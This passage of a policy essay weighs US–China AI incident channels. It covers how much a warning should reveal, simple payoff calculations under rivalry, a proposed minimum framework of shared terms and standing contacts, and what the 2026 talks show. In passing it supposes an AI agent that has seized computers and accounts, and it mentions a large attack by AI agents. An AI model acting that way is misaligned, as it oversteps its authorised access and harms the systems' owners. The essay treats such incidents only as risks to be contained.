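When companies report poorly, a larger share of the messages that arrive come from attackers, so the messages are less convincing. A message is much more convincing if it includes instructions China can use to stop the intrusion, since an attacker would rarely want to reveal them.

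But useful details may also reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Triolo thought that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Suppose that avoiding a misunderstanding is worth 2 points to each country, but that the sender loses 1 point by admitting an accident and the recipient learns secrets worth half a point. With a rivalry coefficient of ψ, a warning is then worth 1 − 2.5ψ to the sender, so it will stay silent if ψ is above 0.4. If better rules on secrecy reduce the sender's loss to 0.2 points and the recipient's gain from the secrets to 0.1, the warning is worth 1.8 − 2.1ψ, and the sender will give it at any ψ up to about 0.86.

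The best warning would therefore contain what the other side needs to stop the incident and little else. It might identify the computers the agent is using and the accounts it has taken over, but not the model's design or training methods. The governments would have to agree in advance on what to include, because officials in an emergency will tend to withhold anything they are unsure about.

Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and a minimum framework that can last despite their rivalry. Sharing terms is the simplest form of coordination, and it makes a common threshold possible. The two countries may still disagree over definitions, because a definition of "loss of control" that covers only the largest models would affect American companies more, while one that covers models anyone can download would affect Chinese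 companies more.

The case for a minimum framework is that rivals should first secure what benefits both even when relations are bad. This could include the definitions, a few contacts always on duty, and regular tests of the line. Each item requires little and helps both sides about equally, so, as with a neutral standard, a government could accept it even if it cared a great deal about the gap. The framework would also have to survive disputes about other matters. China has suspended talks in protest over Taiwan, and if either government could close the line for that reason, it might be unavailable in a crisis. The governments could agree that technical staff will keep the line open even if ministers stop meeting.

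A minimum framework would do little to reduce the dangers of racing. It would help Beijing recognise an American accident but wouldn't make the accident less likely, unless each side used what it learned from the warnings to build safer systems. The Straits Times reports that Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### What the record implies

The events of autumn 2026 count against the strongest claim about rivalry, that governments which see AI as a contest with a single winner will not act together on anything. Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and within about two weeks he was leading the first official AI talks with China since Trump's return to office. The two governments then agreed on an incident channel, and their leaders met again in Shenzhen on the day a stricter chip rule took effect.

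Bessent's warning seems to have been aimed partly at Americans who object to new data centres, according to Bloomberg, so it may not show what he believes. The announcement of a channel also doesn't show that it is operating. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks that Beijing has used the year's summits to drag things out and keep talking. If he is right, some of the apparent coordination may be a way of delaying American restrictions.

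The record better fits a weaker form of the claim, that rivalry prevents cooperation, especially restraint, but leaves room for coordination. Neither government has agreed to slow down, and the one promise that might limit their weapons is unwritten and hard to check. We would also expect this from the earlier calculations, since coordination on equal terms can survive more rivalry than restraint can.

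Explanations other than rivalry fit the record almost as well. The governments may be refusing to slow down because neither can inspect the other's data centres, or because powerful companies would object. Suppose the chance of seeing no agreement on restraint is 95% if rivalry is the main obstacle, and 90% if the inability to inspect is. Someone who began by thinking these two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of the rivalry explanation from 50% to only 51%.

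The Cold War cases don't settle the question either. The ABM Treaty came when relations were improving, the two sides had reached rough parity and satellites had made inspection possible. Any of these might have been decisive. The three agreements are also famous partly because they succeeded, and a fair test would have to include the proposals that failed. Within two years, a new American president, a trade truce and the first large attack by AI agents all affected the US–China talks, so their separate effects are hard to distinguish.

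A more informative case would be a limit that both governments could check and that put little burden on their companies. If one government still refused because the other would gain more, rivalry would be the most likely reason. The exchange on testing that Bessent expects could lead to such a case, for example if the two governments considered requiring developers to run a short test for one agreed danger before releasing any large model.
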